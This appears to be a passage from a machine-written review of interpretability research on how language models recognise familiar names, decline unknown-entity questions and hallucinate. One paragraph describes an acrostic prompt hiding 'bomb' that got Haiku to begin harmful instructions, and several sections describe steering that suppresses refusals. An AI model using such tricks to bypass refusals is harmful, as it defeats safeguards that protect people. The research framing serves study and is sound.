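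3. Common cause: the early MLPs add few facts to the name. Later heads then find little to attend to, and the refusal receives little inhibition. The recognition signal is mostly a by-product of how much the model has retrieved about the name.

More than one of these accounts could apply to the same model. Even the parallel account requires attention heads, because the signal is at the entity token and only heads can carry it to the answer position. But their attention weights don't have to change. If a head always gives the entity token a weight of 0.3, it passes on 0.3 times the signal there, so a stronger signal at the entity token produces a stronger signal at the answer position.

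### What each order predicts when attention is fixed

Researchers could separate these accounts by asking a chat model about famous players and recording every head's attention weights. They would then add the unknown-entity direction at the entity token and run the model again, forcing each head to use its recorded weights. The heads would still copy the edited information from that token, but the edit could no longer change where they attend.

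| Causal order | Steering with attention free | Steering with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|
| In series | Refusals rise | Refusals stay near the unedited rate |
| In parallel | Refusals rise | Refusals rise about as much |
| Common cause | Little change, unless the edit is strong enough to drown out the facts | Much the same as with attention free, because the heads still copy whatever facts remain |

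The share of the effect that depends on changes in attention is roughly

share = (R_free − R_fixed) / (R_free − R_0)

where R_0 is the refusal rate without steering and the other two are the rates with steering. If steering raised refusals from 10% to 90% with attention free, but only to 80% with attention fixed, the share would be 10/80, or about 13%. Most of the effect would then bypass attention changes.

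The edit should be made only at the entity token. If a signal were added at the end-of-instruction tokens, later layers could read it there without any head attending to the name. We could then learn little about how a signal at the name normally works from refusals that continued with attention held fixed.

Holding attention fixed can't distinguish the parallel account from the common-cause account if a strong edit produces refusals in both conditions. A better test would cancel the early MLP updates at a famous name while holding the recognition signal at its usual value. The model should still answer, probably with a guess, if refusals depend on the signal, and should decline if they depend on the missing facts.

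The Gemma results count against a purely serial explanation of steering. Without steering, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined only a third of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities, although attention had few facts about them to deliver. If a missing fact were enough to leave the default refusal in place, the model should have declined most of these questions. Adding the unknown-entity latent made the model refuse almost always, so the edit probably did more than withhold facts, although it may also have blocked false associations that the model would otherwise have used to guess.

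Cheng and colleagues saw a small loss when they held attention fixed, which favours a direct route for refusals of harmful requests. But these refusals don't depend on failing to retrieve a fact, so the result may not apply to refusals involving unfamiliar names.

### Why attribution graphs can't settle the question

In an attribution graph, an edge from a feature at the name to a feature at the answer position can pass through an attention head. For a single head, the edge has the form

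edge = a × w × c

where a is the source feature's activation, w is the head's attention weight, and c is a number set by the model's weights. The graph takes w from the original run and treats it as a constant.

Suppose a "basketball" feature at "Jordan" has a = 2 and c = 1.5, and the head gives the name a weight of 0.50. The edge is then 2 × 1.5 × 0.50 = 1.5. If the weight would have been only 0.12 had the model not recognised Jordan, the edge would have been 0.36, so recognition accounts for 1.14 of the 1.5. But the graph assigns the whole 1.5 to the basketball feature. A recognition feature that affected only the attention weight would have no edge at all.

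Ameisen and colleagues describe this as one of the main limitations of their method, and say it makes the graphs essentially useless in many cases. In one of their examples, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because it copied information from option B, but not how it picked that option over the others.

Their standard follow-up experiments don't fill the gap, because these also hold attention at its original values when a feature is changed. An experiment on harmful requests shows how much this choice can matter. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. Haiku starts to give instructions, then begins a new sentence with "However" and declines to continue. When the researchers switched off features that mark a new sentence and held attention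 fixed, the model mostly stopped producing "However" and refused directly. When they let attention change, the same edit made the model keep complying. The features evidently contribute to this refusal mainly by changing attention, and the graph leaves out that effect.

Lindsey and colleagues don't say explicitly whether they held attention fixed for the questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, but they probably did, because they say their experiments follow Ameisen and colleagues' procedure. If so, raising the known-answer features made Haiku name a sport for Batkin without any change in attention, so the last step, from known-answer features to the refusal, doesn't require such a change. The serial account could still be true, because in ordinary use the known-answer features might become active only after attention has delivered a fact.

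Fixed attention could also help explain why strongly raising the unknown-name features did not produce a refusal for Jordan. If those features normally work partly by reducing attention to the name, fixing attention would have prevented that reduction, and the model would have recalled facts about Jordan as usual. This is speculative, and the features probably also have some effect that doesn't depend on attention, since lowering them did weaken the "can't answer" features for Batkin. Repeating the Jordan experiment without fixing attention would test this explanation.

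The Jordan graph also contains a form of common cause, since features specific to Jordan both support the answer and help suppress the refusal. The graph can show that both paths exist, but not how much the heads' attention to "Jordan" depended on either.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Anthropic published a method for explaining attention scores in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at two positions as sums of features. A head's score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it also splits into a sum:

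score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_i W_Q) · (g_j W_K) / √d_h + remaining terms

Here a_i and f_i are the activation and direction of feature i at the position that attends, and b_j and g_j are those of feature j at the position it attends to. W_Q and W_K are the matrices the head uses to compute queries and keys. The remaining terms come from biases and from what the autoencoders don't reconstruct.

Applying this to Michael Jordan could separate two explanations for the attention gap between known and unknown names. If the largest terms paired a feature for "asking about a sport" with a recognition feature at "Jordan", that would support a separate recognition signal. If they paired it with a "basketball" feature instead, the model might attend more to familiar names simply because their tokens carry relevant facts.

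Kamath and colleagues studied repeated names, opposites, multiple-choice questions and checking whether a statement is correct, but not known and unknown names. The multiple-choice case is the closest in structure to name recognition. Some heads attend to an option because it carries a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option can change Haiku's choice. A feature that assesses the information at a position can therefore control whether later heads attend to that position, as the recognition signal supposedly does.

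In a prompt about someone called Aunt Sally, they had to edit 3% to 10% of the attention heads to stop Haiku from repeating her name, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Fixing attention would prevent this compensation as well as the effect under study, so the share in the formula above is only an estimate.

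The method explains a head's score for one position at a time. But the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find which of those positions were important. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool for examining attention heads that Anthropic released in May 2026, has the same limitation.

None of the four case studies in *HeadVis* compares familiar with unfamiliar names, although one involves place names. Luger and colleagues gave Haiku 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", each list including one foreign city. In 98% of them, one head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. That head responds to whether places belong together, not to whether their names are familiar.

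Whether the same head attends to a word can also depend strongly on information an earlier head added there, even when the word is irrelevant. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", because an earlier head had written features for Zambia at the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

Two methods from other groups could be applied to recognition. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the query-key space into a few interpretable parts, and known and unknown names would be a natural contrast to use with it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a model's weights to estimate which features would attract attention from heads in the next layer. This second method would need some adaptation,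 because in Gemma 2 2B the known-entity latent is five layers before the first main attribute extraction head.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections and then traces which features affect each remaining query and key. The sparse model needed about a sixteenth as many pairs of positions as the ordinary one to account for 90% of the attribution. The experiments covered four standard tasks, none of which tests name recognition.

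### Opening a gate or supplying an answer

A refusal works like a gate if removing it doesn't change what the model would answer. We can judge whether an edit opened the gate or supplied an answer by looking at what the model then says. If features taken from a question about Jordan make the model answer "basketball" for Batkin, they probably supplied the sport. If the model names another sport, they probably only removed the refusal, and the model gave a guess it already had.

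By this test, the edit that made Haiku answer "chess" for Batkin opened a gate. The result also counts against a strict version of the common-cause account, because the edit removed the refusal without bringing in facts about Jordan. However, the edit was far above normal strength, so it is better evidence that the two effects can be separated than that they occur separately in normal use.

In the informal forum experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, it looks more like the added features supplied the answer, since adding Jordan's features raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%. A result in Arabic from the same experiment supports this reading. Asked to complete a sentence about which city the Eiffel Tower is in, the model gave Dubai as its most likely answer, at 31.9%. Adding the Eiffel Tower features to a sentence about an invented tower raised "Dubai"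 from 2.8% to 6.8% at normal strength and 7.5% at double strength, so the features seem to have carried over the model's false association between the Eiffel Tower and Dubai. However, Dubai did not become the top answer, and a few prompts in one forum post are weak evidence about how the model works in general.

The base model doesn't refuse by default, so a more useful version of the experiment would use a chat model. It would add only the basketball features to the Batkin question and leave the known-answer features at their original level. If the model stopped refusing, the presence of a fact would be enough to prevent the refusal, as the serial account requires. If the model still refused, preventing the refusal would require some further signal that the answer is known.

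### Which experiments exist

The table lists the most direct tests of the causal order and the closest results for each.

| Test | Closest existing result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with attention fixed | Done for harmful requests, and probably for the known-answer features in Haiku | Refusal rates when only the entity token is steered |
| Give a famous name the attention weights of an unfamiliar one | Geva and colleagues blocked attention to names, but measured recall | Refusal rates in a chat model |
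| Remove a famous name's facts but keep its recognition signal | Geva and colleagues cancelled early MLP updates, but measured which facts remained | Control of the recognition signal, and refusal rates |
| Trace attention scores to recognition features | Done for other tasks in Haiku | A comparison of known and unknown names |

It is unclear whether anyone has run the missing versions. Changing only the attention weights would be especially informative, because it leaves the name's facts and its recognition signal untouched. If a chat model then declined to name Michael Jordan's sport, weak attention alone could cause a refusal. If it guessed another sport instead, a refusal would require more than a missing fact. Gemma 2's weights are public, so researchers outside the large companies could run this test on the two main extraction heads.

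## Recognised names and unknown facts

A model can recognise a name without having learned the fact needed to answer a question about it. If recognising the name is enough to switch off the default refusal, the model will give a wrong answer where it should have declined. Lindsey and colleagues found what looks like an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher.

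| | Model has learned the fact | Model has not learned the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the name | Michael Jordan's sport: Haiku answers correctly | A paper by Andrej Karpathy: Haiku names one he didn't write |
| Does not recognise the name | Facts about a game under a rare abbreviation: Gemma 2 2B tends to be less accurate | Michael Batkin's sport: Haiku declines |

A model that answers when it recognises a name and declines when it doesn't handles Jordan and Batkin correctly. But it makes a confident error about Karpathy, and it can decline to give a fact about a game when the question uses a less common name, even though it has stored the fact under the more common one.

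A signal at the name often can't reflect whether the model knows the requested fact, because the name may come before the words that specify the fact, as in "Andrej Karpathy was born in". The request to Haiku puts "paper" before the name, so the model could in principle have taken the missing fact into account.

### Karpathy and Batson

When asked to "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy", Haiku gives "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known deep learning paper that Karpathy did not co-write. Its reply to the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the Haiku study, is an apology, with the explanation that Batson may be a researcher but that the model has no reliable information about a specific paper.

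The graph for Batson resembles the one for Michael Batkin, with input from two features that seem to represent unknown names. None of the known-answer features was active. When Lindsey and colleagues activated them, the "can't answer" and unknown-name features weakened and Haiku made up an answer. The effect grew as they activated the known-answer features more strongly.

For Karpathy, several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the "can't answer" and unknown-name features. When the researchers substantially suppressed the known-answer and known-entity features, the features they had inhibited became more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer. For Batson, editing the same group of features made Haiku answer a question it had otherwise declined.

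### Testing the explanation

Lindsey and colleagues' explanation depends on four claims:

1. Haiku doesn't know a paper by Karpathy.
2. It recognises his name, which activates the known-answer features.
3. These features suppress the default refusal.
4. Haiku then guesses a title that fits what it knows about him.

The wrong answer alone doesn't establish the first claim, because Haiku might have learned the titles of Karpathy's papers and still retrieved somebody else's, as in the extraction hallucinations that Yu, Cao and colleagues describe. In that case, the known-answer features would have correctly indicated that the model had an answer, and retrieval would have failed. Asking Haiku to pick out Karpathy's papers from a list would help distinguish these possibilities. For Batson, the evidence that Haiku didn't know the answer is a little better, because the model made something up once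 it no longer refused.

The second claim has the most direct support, since the researchers found the features active on the unedited question about Karpathy and inactive on the one about Batson. But some activation isn't enough to produce an answer, since Haiku still declined when the same group of features reached 28% of its Jordan activation for Michael Batkin. Karpathy's name must either activate the group more strongly or also suppress the refusal in other ways, perhaps through features specific to him.

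Suppressing the known-answer features made Haiku decline to answer, as the third claim predicts. This result is clearer than the one for Jordan, where a similar edit disrupted the answer without producing an apology. However, the edit had to be strong, and Che and Li caution that large edits can activate pathways the model doesn't ordinarily use. Setting the features to zero would better test whether their weak activation normally prevents the refusal.

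The last claim is an interpretation, but a reasonable one, because Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is among the best known in that field. If his name led Haiku to give that title, blocking attention to the name should change the title. A simpler check would be to ask for a paper by an equally famous biologist, since a model that gives the same famous paper whoever the author is would name it again.

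Lindsey and colleagues introduce the explanation with "perhaps". They compare one researcher whose name Haiku recognises with one whose name it doesn't, which can't show how common the mechanism is. Others could test the explanation on hundreds of names. If it is correct, the activation of the known-answer features should predict whether Haiku answers, but be much worse at predicting which of its answers are right.

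The explanation also assumes that recognising a name suppresses a refusal the model would otherwise give, but some models hardly ever refuse. Brzezinka sampled 2,520 answers from four Bielik models about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. These models made up biographies for people they didn't recognise, so mistaken recognition can't be the general cause of their errors.

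### How often models are wrong about names they recognise

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports figures for more recent models, based on questions about public figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 92.7% of them. For those people, its answers agreed with Wikidata 97.1% of the time on age, 92.6% on occupation and 87.2% on country of residence. Some of the disagreements about residence may be errors in Wikidata, since people move. But these are basic facts about prominent people, and naming a paper is probably harder.

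That study measured recognition by what the model claims, which may differ from its internal signal. Sonnet 5.5 falsely claimed to know 5.1% of invented names, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to know 14% to 20%. When a real person's name was slightly altered, Sonnet 5.5 took it for the original in 66% of cases. This helps when a user mistypes a name, but it produces a confident mistake when the name belongs to somebody else.

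Cheang and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown for LLaMA-3-8B, which completed 12,293 factual statements and got 8,787 wrong. They classed 1,406 of the errors (16%) as dependent on the name, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The table shows how the results varied with the subject's Wikipedia page views.

| Subjects | Correct | Errors that depend on the name | Other errors |
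|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Popularity is only a rough guide to recognition, but the model probably recognises most of the names in the most viewed group. If it answered every question about this group, nearly half of its answers would be wrong. Errors like the one about Karpathy probably belong in the middle column, where the figures rise as subjects become more popular.

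The figures in the middle column may also be too low. Cheang and colleagues counted an error as dependent on the name only if blocking attention to the name changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer, a threshold that many correct answers would also miss.

An answer about a recognised name can also be partly right. The small Bielik models often identified a famous athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The familiarity signal is a weak predictor of such errors. In the largest Bielik model, a measure of how activity spreads across the MLP neurons separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.972, but it separated reliable from unreliable answers about the famous athletes with an AUROC of only 0.681. The model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer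 predicted reliability about as well, with an AUROC of 0.701.

Comparing several answers to the same question seems to work better. Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely they varied. In the largest model, this measure identified unreliable answers with an AUROC of 0.872. But the test covered all 126 athletes, including 84 obscure or invented ones, so part of the score may come from separating familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The method will also miss an error that the model repeats in every answer.

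### Declining when the model knows the answer

A model can also make the opposite error and decline a question about a familiar entity. Gemma-4-12B declines mostly when athletes are unfamiliar, but it also declined in all five samples for 7 of Brzezinka's 42 famous athletes.

Sometimes the kind of entity seems to matter more than the name. Ferrando and colleagues found that the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, declined almost every question about basketball players. It could presumably have answered some of them correctly.

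Training a model to decline more often can make this error more common. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions that it had answered wrongly while making little use of the name, and to keep its original answers to 1,000 questions that it had answered correctly. They then tested it on 200 new questions of each type.

| New questions, by the model's original answer | Refused after training |
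|---|---|
| Wrong, with little use of the name | 82% |
| Wrong, and dependent on the name | 28% |
| Correct | 29.5% |

The trained model learned to decline when it had little to recall, but it refused questions it had answered correctly about as often as questions that had produced name-dependent errors. Training on the name-dependent errors instead produced a model that refused only 33% of new questions of the same kind.

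This fits the idea that refusal training relies on a signal that indicates whether the model is recalling something about the name, but not whether what it recalls is true.

### A latent for uncertainty about the answer

The latent in Gemma 2B that separates right answers from wrong ones concerns the answer, not the name. Ferrando and colleagues searched for it at the token "model", in the marker that opens the model's turn, by which point the model has processed the whole question. Leaving out questions the model declined, they compared each latent's activation before right and wrong answers:

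t = (μ_right − μ_wrong) / √(σ²_right / n_right + σ²_wrong / n_wrong)

Here μ is the latent's average activation, σ² its variance and n the number of answers. A t far from zero means that the averages differ by more than expected from the scatter within each group. This measure uses how strongly a latent fires, whereas the search for recognition latents used only whether it fired. The researchers again looked for latents that worked across different kinds of entity.

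The best latent in Gemma 2B was in layer 13 of 18 and had an AUROC of 0.732. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar separation in Gemma 2 9B.

The Gemma 2B latent also activates on text about undisclosed facts. That text doesn't depend on unfamiliar names, so this is some evidence that the latent represents uncertainty more generally.

Even so, the score may partly reflect name recognition. The questions covered both known and unknown entities, and the model will have made more mistakes about the unknown ones, so a latent that only detected unfamiliar names could also score above chance. A cleaner test would compare right and wrong answers about the same film, for instance when the model gets the director right but the year wrong. Leaving out refusals could also lower the score, because it removes the questions on which the model was uncertain enough to decline.

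*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of ignorance in a similar way. A model can detect an unfamiliar name from a few neighbouring tokens that it hasn't seen together before, but to detect a missing fact it has to connect an entity with a relation. The paper reports directions that indicate, before the model answers, whether it will recall a particular fact. Haiku might therefore have contained some sign that it couldn't recall a paper by Karpathy, but nobody has tested this.

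### Questions with no valid answer

Recognising names can't help with a question that has no correct answer. The cotangent of −540° is undefined, and the Python expression (1).startswith("1") raises an error because 1 is a number, not text. Models still sometimes answer "0" to the first and "True" to the second.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested whether models internally detect that a question is impossible. They call this "recognition", but it has nothing to do with names. They built matched answerable and unanswerable prompts in 16 categories of maths and 8 of code, and gave them to eleven chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

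For each model, the researchers removed the 100 main directions along which answerable prompts vary, which mostly reflect topic and wording. They then took the average difference between unanswerable and answerable prompts, called the impossibility direction. It separated the two kinds of prompt in held-out data with an average AUROC of 0.939. Prompt length can't explain the whole result, since the method still reached 0.799 on a separate set of maths problems matched for length.

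Du and Hu argue that the models detect the impossibility but that this does not trigger a refusal. They found an average cosine of 0.087 between the impossibility direction and the direction for refusing harmful requests, which means the two are nearly perpendicular.

The angle is weak evidence that the two directions are unconnected, because an MLP can read one direction and write to another at right angles. In Gemma-4-12B, the familiarity and refusal directions are also nearly at right angles, yet steering along the familiarity direction removed every refusal about unfamiliar athletes. Refusing harmful requests may also be the wrong comparison. Haiku's "can't answer" features, which fire when the Assistant questions a premise, seem closer to what these questions require.

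Du and Hu made one closer comparison, between the impossibility direction and a direction separating responses that acknowledged the problem from responses that answered anyway. The average cosine between the two was 0.40. The models' behaviour is better evidence than this cosine that detection often fails to produce a refusal. In each combination of model and dataset that Du and Hu checked, the model explicitly refused none of the 50 unanswerable prompts.

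Steering with the impossibility direction can change the response. In Mistral-7B, adding it made the model treat answerable questions as invalid more often than adding a random direction did, by 33 percentage points in maths and 35 in code. Subtracting it made the model treat unanswerable questions as invalid less often, by 38 points in maths and 44 in code. Results in the other three models were mixed, and neither edit worked on maths in Qwen3-14B. These figures come from the best of four steering strengths and rely on labels that a language model helped to assign and the first author only partly reviewed.

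The effect was weaker for factual questions whose answer was missing from an accompanying passage. Adding the direction to answerable versions of these questions changed the response by only 4 to 24 points more than a random direction did. A signal for impossible sums may therefore help little with a question like the one about Karpathy, which has a correct answer that the model may not have learned.

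## Whether the model uses the signal or steering overrides it

Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, and Lindsey and colleagues steered Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both used much larger changes than an ordinary question would produce, so their experiments don't show whether the recognition signal affects refusals at its normal strength.

Two papers from 2026 examined this question in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Che and Li set the published latents to values they had observed on ordinary questions. Galeone and colleagues compared directions that detect invented names with a direction that promotes refusals.

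### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li distinguish four claims that researchers make about features and often run together. The table applies them to the unknown-entity latent.

| Claim | What it says about the latent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | It responds more to names the model doesn't recognise | It separates known from unknown names in new data |
| Control | Changing it changes how often the model declines | Steering works, and researchers report how far it went beyond the natural range |
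| Sufficiency | The value it takes on unfamiliar names is enough to make the model decline | Giving that value to a question about a familiar name produces refusals |
| Use | The model's refusals depend on it | Taking the natural value away reduces refusals, or restoring it after an earlier edit brings them back |

Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments mainly support the first two claims. The last two are about what the model does without steering, and neither implies the other. A signal can be enough to cause a refusal without being necessary, since the model may have other ways of reaching the same decision, and it can also be necessary without being enough.

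### Installation, removal and rescue

To test the last two claims, Che and Li pair a question k about a known entity with a question u of the same type about an unknown one. Let Z_k and Z_u be the latent's values on the two unedited questions, and let Y(q, z) be the rate at which the model declines question q when the latent has the value z. Averaged over all pairs, the natural contrast is

Δ = Y(u, Z_u) − Y(k, Z_k)

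This is how much more often the model declines questions about unknown entities. Installation gives the known question the value from the unknown one, and removal does the reverse:

installation = (Y(k, Z_u) − Y(k, Z_k)) / Δ

removal = (Y(u, Z_u) − Y(u, Z_k)) / Δ

A score of 1 means that the swap accounts for the whole contrast, and a score of 0 means that it changes nothing.

Downstream rescue starts with a different edit, made at an earlier layer, that changes the latent and makes the model decline less often. The researchers leave that edit in place and restore the latent to its natural value further on:

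rescue = (Y_restored − Y_edited) / (Y(u, Z_u) − Y_edited)

If the earlier edit lowered refusals by 20 points and restoring the latent brought back 5, the rescue score would be 0.25.

They treat the installation score as the measure of sufficiency and the larger of the other two scores as the measure of the model's use of the signal. Taking the larger is reasonable because either test can miss a signal that the model uses, for instance when the model stores the same information in several places.

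Setting a latent to a chosen value z takes a small calculation. If p is the latent's current reading, before the autoencoder applies its threshold, the edit is

x_new = x + ((z − p) / g) d

where g is how much the reading rises when one unit of the direction d is added. For the unknown-entity latent g is about 0.285. Raising its reading from 4.8, the median for unknown names, to 15.5 therefore takes (15.5 − 4.8) / 0.285, or about 38 units of d. The published steering added 400 to 550.

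### The published latents at natural strength

Che and Li first repeated the original steering with the unknown-entity latent at α = 400. Gemma declined 79.0% of 400 questions about unknown entities, up from 33.0%, and the rate rose by 42 to 52 percentage points for each of the four kinds of entity. This supports the claim that steering with the latent can control whether Gemma declines to answer.

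The effect is smaller than the nearly 100% originally reported, partly because the answers were scored differently. Ferrando and colleagues searched for stock phrases, a method that would have given 92.3% on the same 400 answers. Che and Li had a language model classify each answer, counting a reply as declining only if it contained no substantive answer. Some steered replies presumably used the language of refusal and then answered anyway. The classifier agreed well with two human annotators (balanced accuracy 0.94).

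They then took 400 new questions and edited the latent only at the entity token.

| Latent at the entity token | Reading | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | median 4.8 | 37.0% |
| High, but within the natural range | about 15.5 | 38.5% |
| As high as the published steering | about 117 | 49.0% |

The middle value is close to the 95th percentile for unknown names, so it corresponds to a name the latent marks as very unfamiliar. This value raised refusals by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The extreme value raised them by 12.0 points, but no unedited question produced a reading above 31.7.

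The extreme edit may have worked through pathways that the model doesn't ordinarily use, but Che and Li's figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the latent has a weak effect that grows in proportion to its value. The natural edit raised the typical reading by about 11 units and the extreme edit by about 112, and refusal changed by roughly 1.4 and 1.1 points per ten units, respectively. On either interpretation, the latent does little at the strengths it normally reaches.

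The published method also edits the tokens after the name, and it raised refusals by 46 points, nearly four times as much as changing the same reading at the entity token alone. The two experiments used different samples of questions, but that can't plausibly explain a gap this large. Most of the published effect therefore seems to depend on editing the tokens after the name.

For the swaps, Che and Li used 148 pairs of questions. Gemma declined 45 of the questions about known entities and 86 of those about unknown ones, so the natural contrast is 41 in 148, or 27.7 points. (The refusal rate for unknown entities is higher here than in the other two samples, perhaps because the mix of questions differs.)

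| Latent | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The unknown-entity latent's score of 0.122 means that setting it to its natural value raised refusals by 0.122 × 27.7 ≈ 3.4 points. Of the questions about known entities, 13 went from answered to declined and 8 went from declined to answered, a net increase of 5 refusals.

None of these four effects is clearly different from zero. But with 148 pairs, we can't rule out a moderate effect, since the interval for the unknown-entity latent's installation score runs from about −0.10 to 0.34. Removal with the known-entity latent is the most likely to have a real effect. Raising this latent's value on unknown names to the level of known names lowered refusals by 5.4 points, with an interval that just reaches zero. The same latent barely reduced refusals in the original steering experiment.

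The scores are low partly because the unknown-entity latent differs little between the two groups. Its average reading was only 4.6 units higher for the unknown entity in a pair, while the published steering raises it by 113 units, about 25 times as much.

The known-entity latent did no better in the recall test with common and rare names. Over 500 questions, copying its value from the common-name prompt led to one fewer correct answer. Copying the whole residual stream led to 53 more, close to the 56 more from using the common name itself.

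### Checking that the tests can find an effect

Che and Li also applied the method to two cases where they expected larger effects, because its scores for these latents would be uninformative if it gave low scores to everything.

The first was a refusal direction in the same model, derived from prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or refuse. At layer 15, they set the value along this direction at the last token of the prompt to its average for refusals. This raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts, with an interval from 18 to 39, so an edit within the natural range can have a large effect in Gemma. This is a good check on the method, but an easier test than the one used for the recognition latents, because the edit was at the position where the answer begins and later heads didn't have to carry it there from the name.

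The second was a grammar task in Pythia-70M, a very small research model. After "The nurse" the model should prefer "is", and after "The nurses" it should prefer "are". Earlier research by Marks and colleagues had identified 147 autoencoder features, spread over six layers, that help the model choose. Che and Li tested the whole set on nouns that had played no part in finding the features. They measured the logit of the singular verb minus the logit of the plural one, which averaged −3.21 for plural subjects and +4.10 for singular subjects. Installing the singular values into the plural prompts brought the difference to +3.71:

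installation = (3.71 + 3.21) / (4.10 + 3.21) ≈ 0.95

Removal scored 0.95 and rescue 0.88, so a set of features can come close to accounting for a behaviour at natural strength. But this set had 147 features across six layers, which gives it an advantage over a single latent in one layer. Grammatical number is also a much simpler property than whether a model recognises a person's name.

The grammar task also showed that the result depends on how researchers write a value into the model. A second method matched the requested autoencoder readings far more closely, but its installation score fell to 0.80 and its rescue score to 0.56. Its removal score barely changed, at 0.98. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the autoencoder's readings, so an edit can match those readings almost perfectly while changing the residual stream in the wrong way.

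### Whole directions in Gemma and Llama

A single latent may represent recognition poorly even if the model relies heavily on recognition. Che and Li therefore tested a broader direction, the difference between the average residual streams for known and unknown entities. They used the entity token at layer 15 in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and derived the direction from entities that didn't appear in the test.

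| Questions declined | Gemma, of 148 | Llama, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity, unedited | 45 | 120 |
| Known entity, with the unknown entity's value | 56 | 280 |
| Unknown entity, unedited | 86 | 299 |
| Unknown entity, with the known entity's value | 61 | 287 |
| Unknown entity, after an edit at an earlier layer | 64 | 249 |
| The same, with the direction restored | 66 | 262 |

Installation scores higher than removal in Llama but lower in Gemma. In Llama, installation accounts for 160 of the 179 extra refusals (a score of 0.89) and removal accounts for 12 (0.07). In Gemma, installation scores 0.27 and removal 0.61.

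Suppose a model represents "this name is unfamiliar" in two places. If either copy is enough to make it decline, adding one will cause refusals but removing one will have no effect, roughly as in Llama. If the model needs both copies to decline, adding one will have little effect but removing one will prevent refusals, roughly as in Gemma.

The rescue scores fit this explanation for Gemma but not for Llama. If Gemma needs both copies, restoring one after an earlier edit has damaged both shouldn't help much, and it recovered only 2 of the 22 lost refusals. Restoring one copy should bring back nearly all of Llama's lost refusals if either copy is enough, but it recovered 13 of 50. The earlier edit may have disrupted something else in Llama that refusals depend on.

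These results suggest much more strongly than the single-latent results that the models use the recognition signal. In Llama, inserting a natural value at one token raised refusals by 40 points, without any oversized vector. In Gemma, removing the natural value lowered refusals by 17 points (interval 10 to 24), which is fairly direct evidence that Gemma's refusals depend on something at the name.

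It is uncertain what the direction represents. It is a difference between the averages for known and unknown entities, so it includes every way in which the two tend to differ. It may partly represent the facts that the early layers have retrieved, which would favour the common-cause account.

### Detecting invented names without declining

Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real things. Gemma made up answers to most of the first group, although a simple classifier applied to its activations at the last token of the prompt could tell the two groups apart without error from layer 5 on.

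They then measured the angle between a detection direction and a refusal direction. Both came from the model's output weights, which contain one vector for each token in the vocabulary. To get the detection direction, they averaged the vectors for five cautious openings, including "Unfortunately" and "There", and subtracted the average for five confident ones, including "The" and "Paris". They calculated the refusal direction in the same way from two other short lists, one with "No" and "cannot" and the other with "Yes" and "is".

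The cosine between the two directions was 0.12 (an angle of about 83°). Identical directions have a cosine of 1, and unrelated ones in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so these two are slightly related but far from identical. A second detection direction, which the researchers derived from activations instead of word lists, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

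The exact angle depends on the choice of words. "I" is on the positive side of both lists and "The" is on the negative side of both, which raises the cosine, while "It" is on opposite sides, which lowers it. The detection direction also promotes openings such as "Unfortunately", so it is partly a direction for cautious replies.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports that adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 substantially reduced made-up answers about invented things, from about 70% to about 40%, and the model still answered all 50 real questions. Steering with the direction derived from activations instead made the model decline less often.

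The researchers also tried rotating the detection direction by 15° towards refusal. On a harder set of questions, this raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly declined one of 55 real questions. But they don't report results for the unrotated direction on that set. In an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the unrotated direction produced refusals for 17 and the rotated one for 18, so the rotation may have contributed little.

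Galeone and colleagues reject the idea that the angle predicts whether steering will work. They found similar angles in three other models, including a small Llama model that declined every question about invented things. The angle was also almost identical in the base version of Gemma, which has not been trained to decline. The angle mostly describes the model's output vocabulary, not any indirect route from recognition to refusal.

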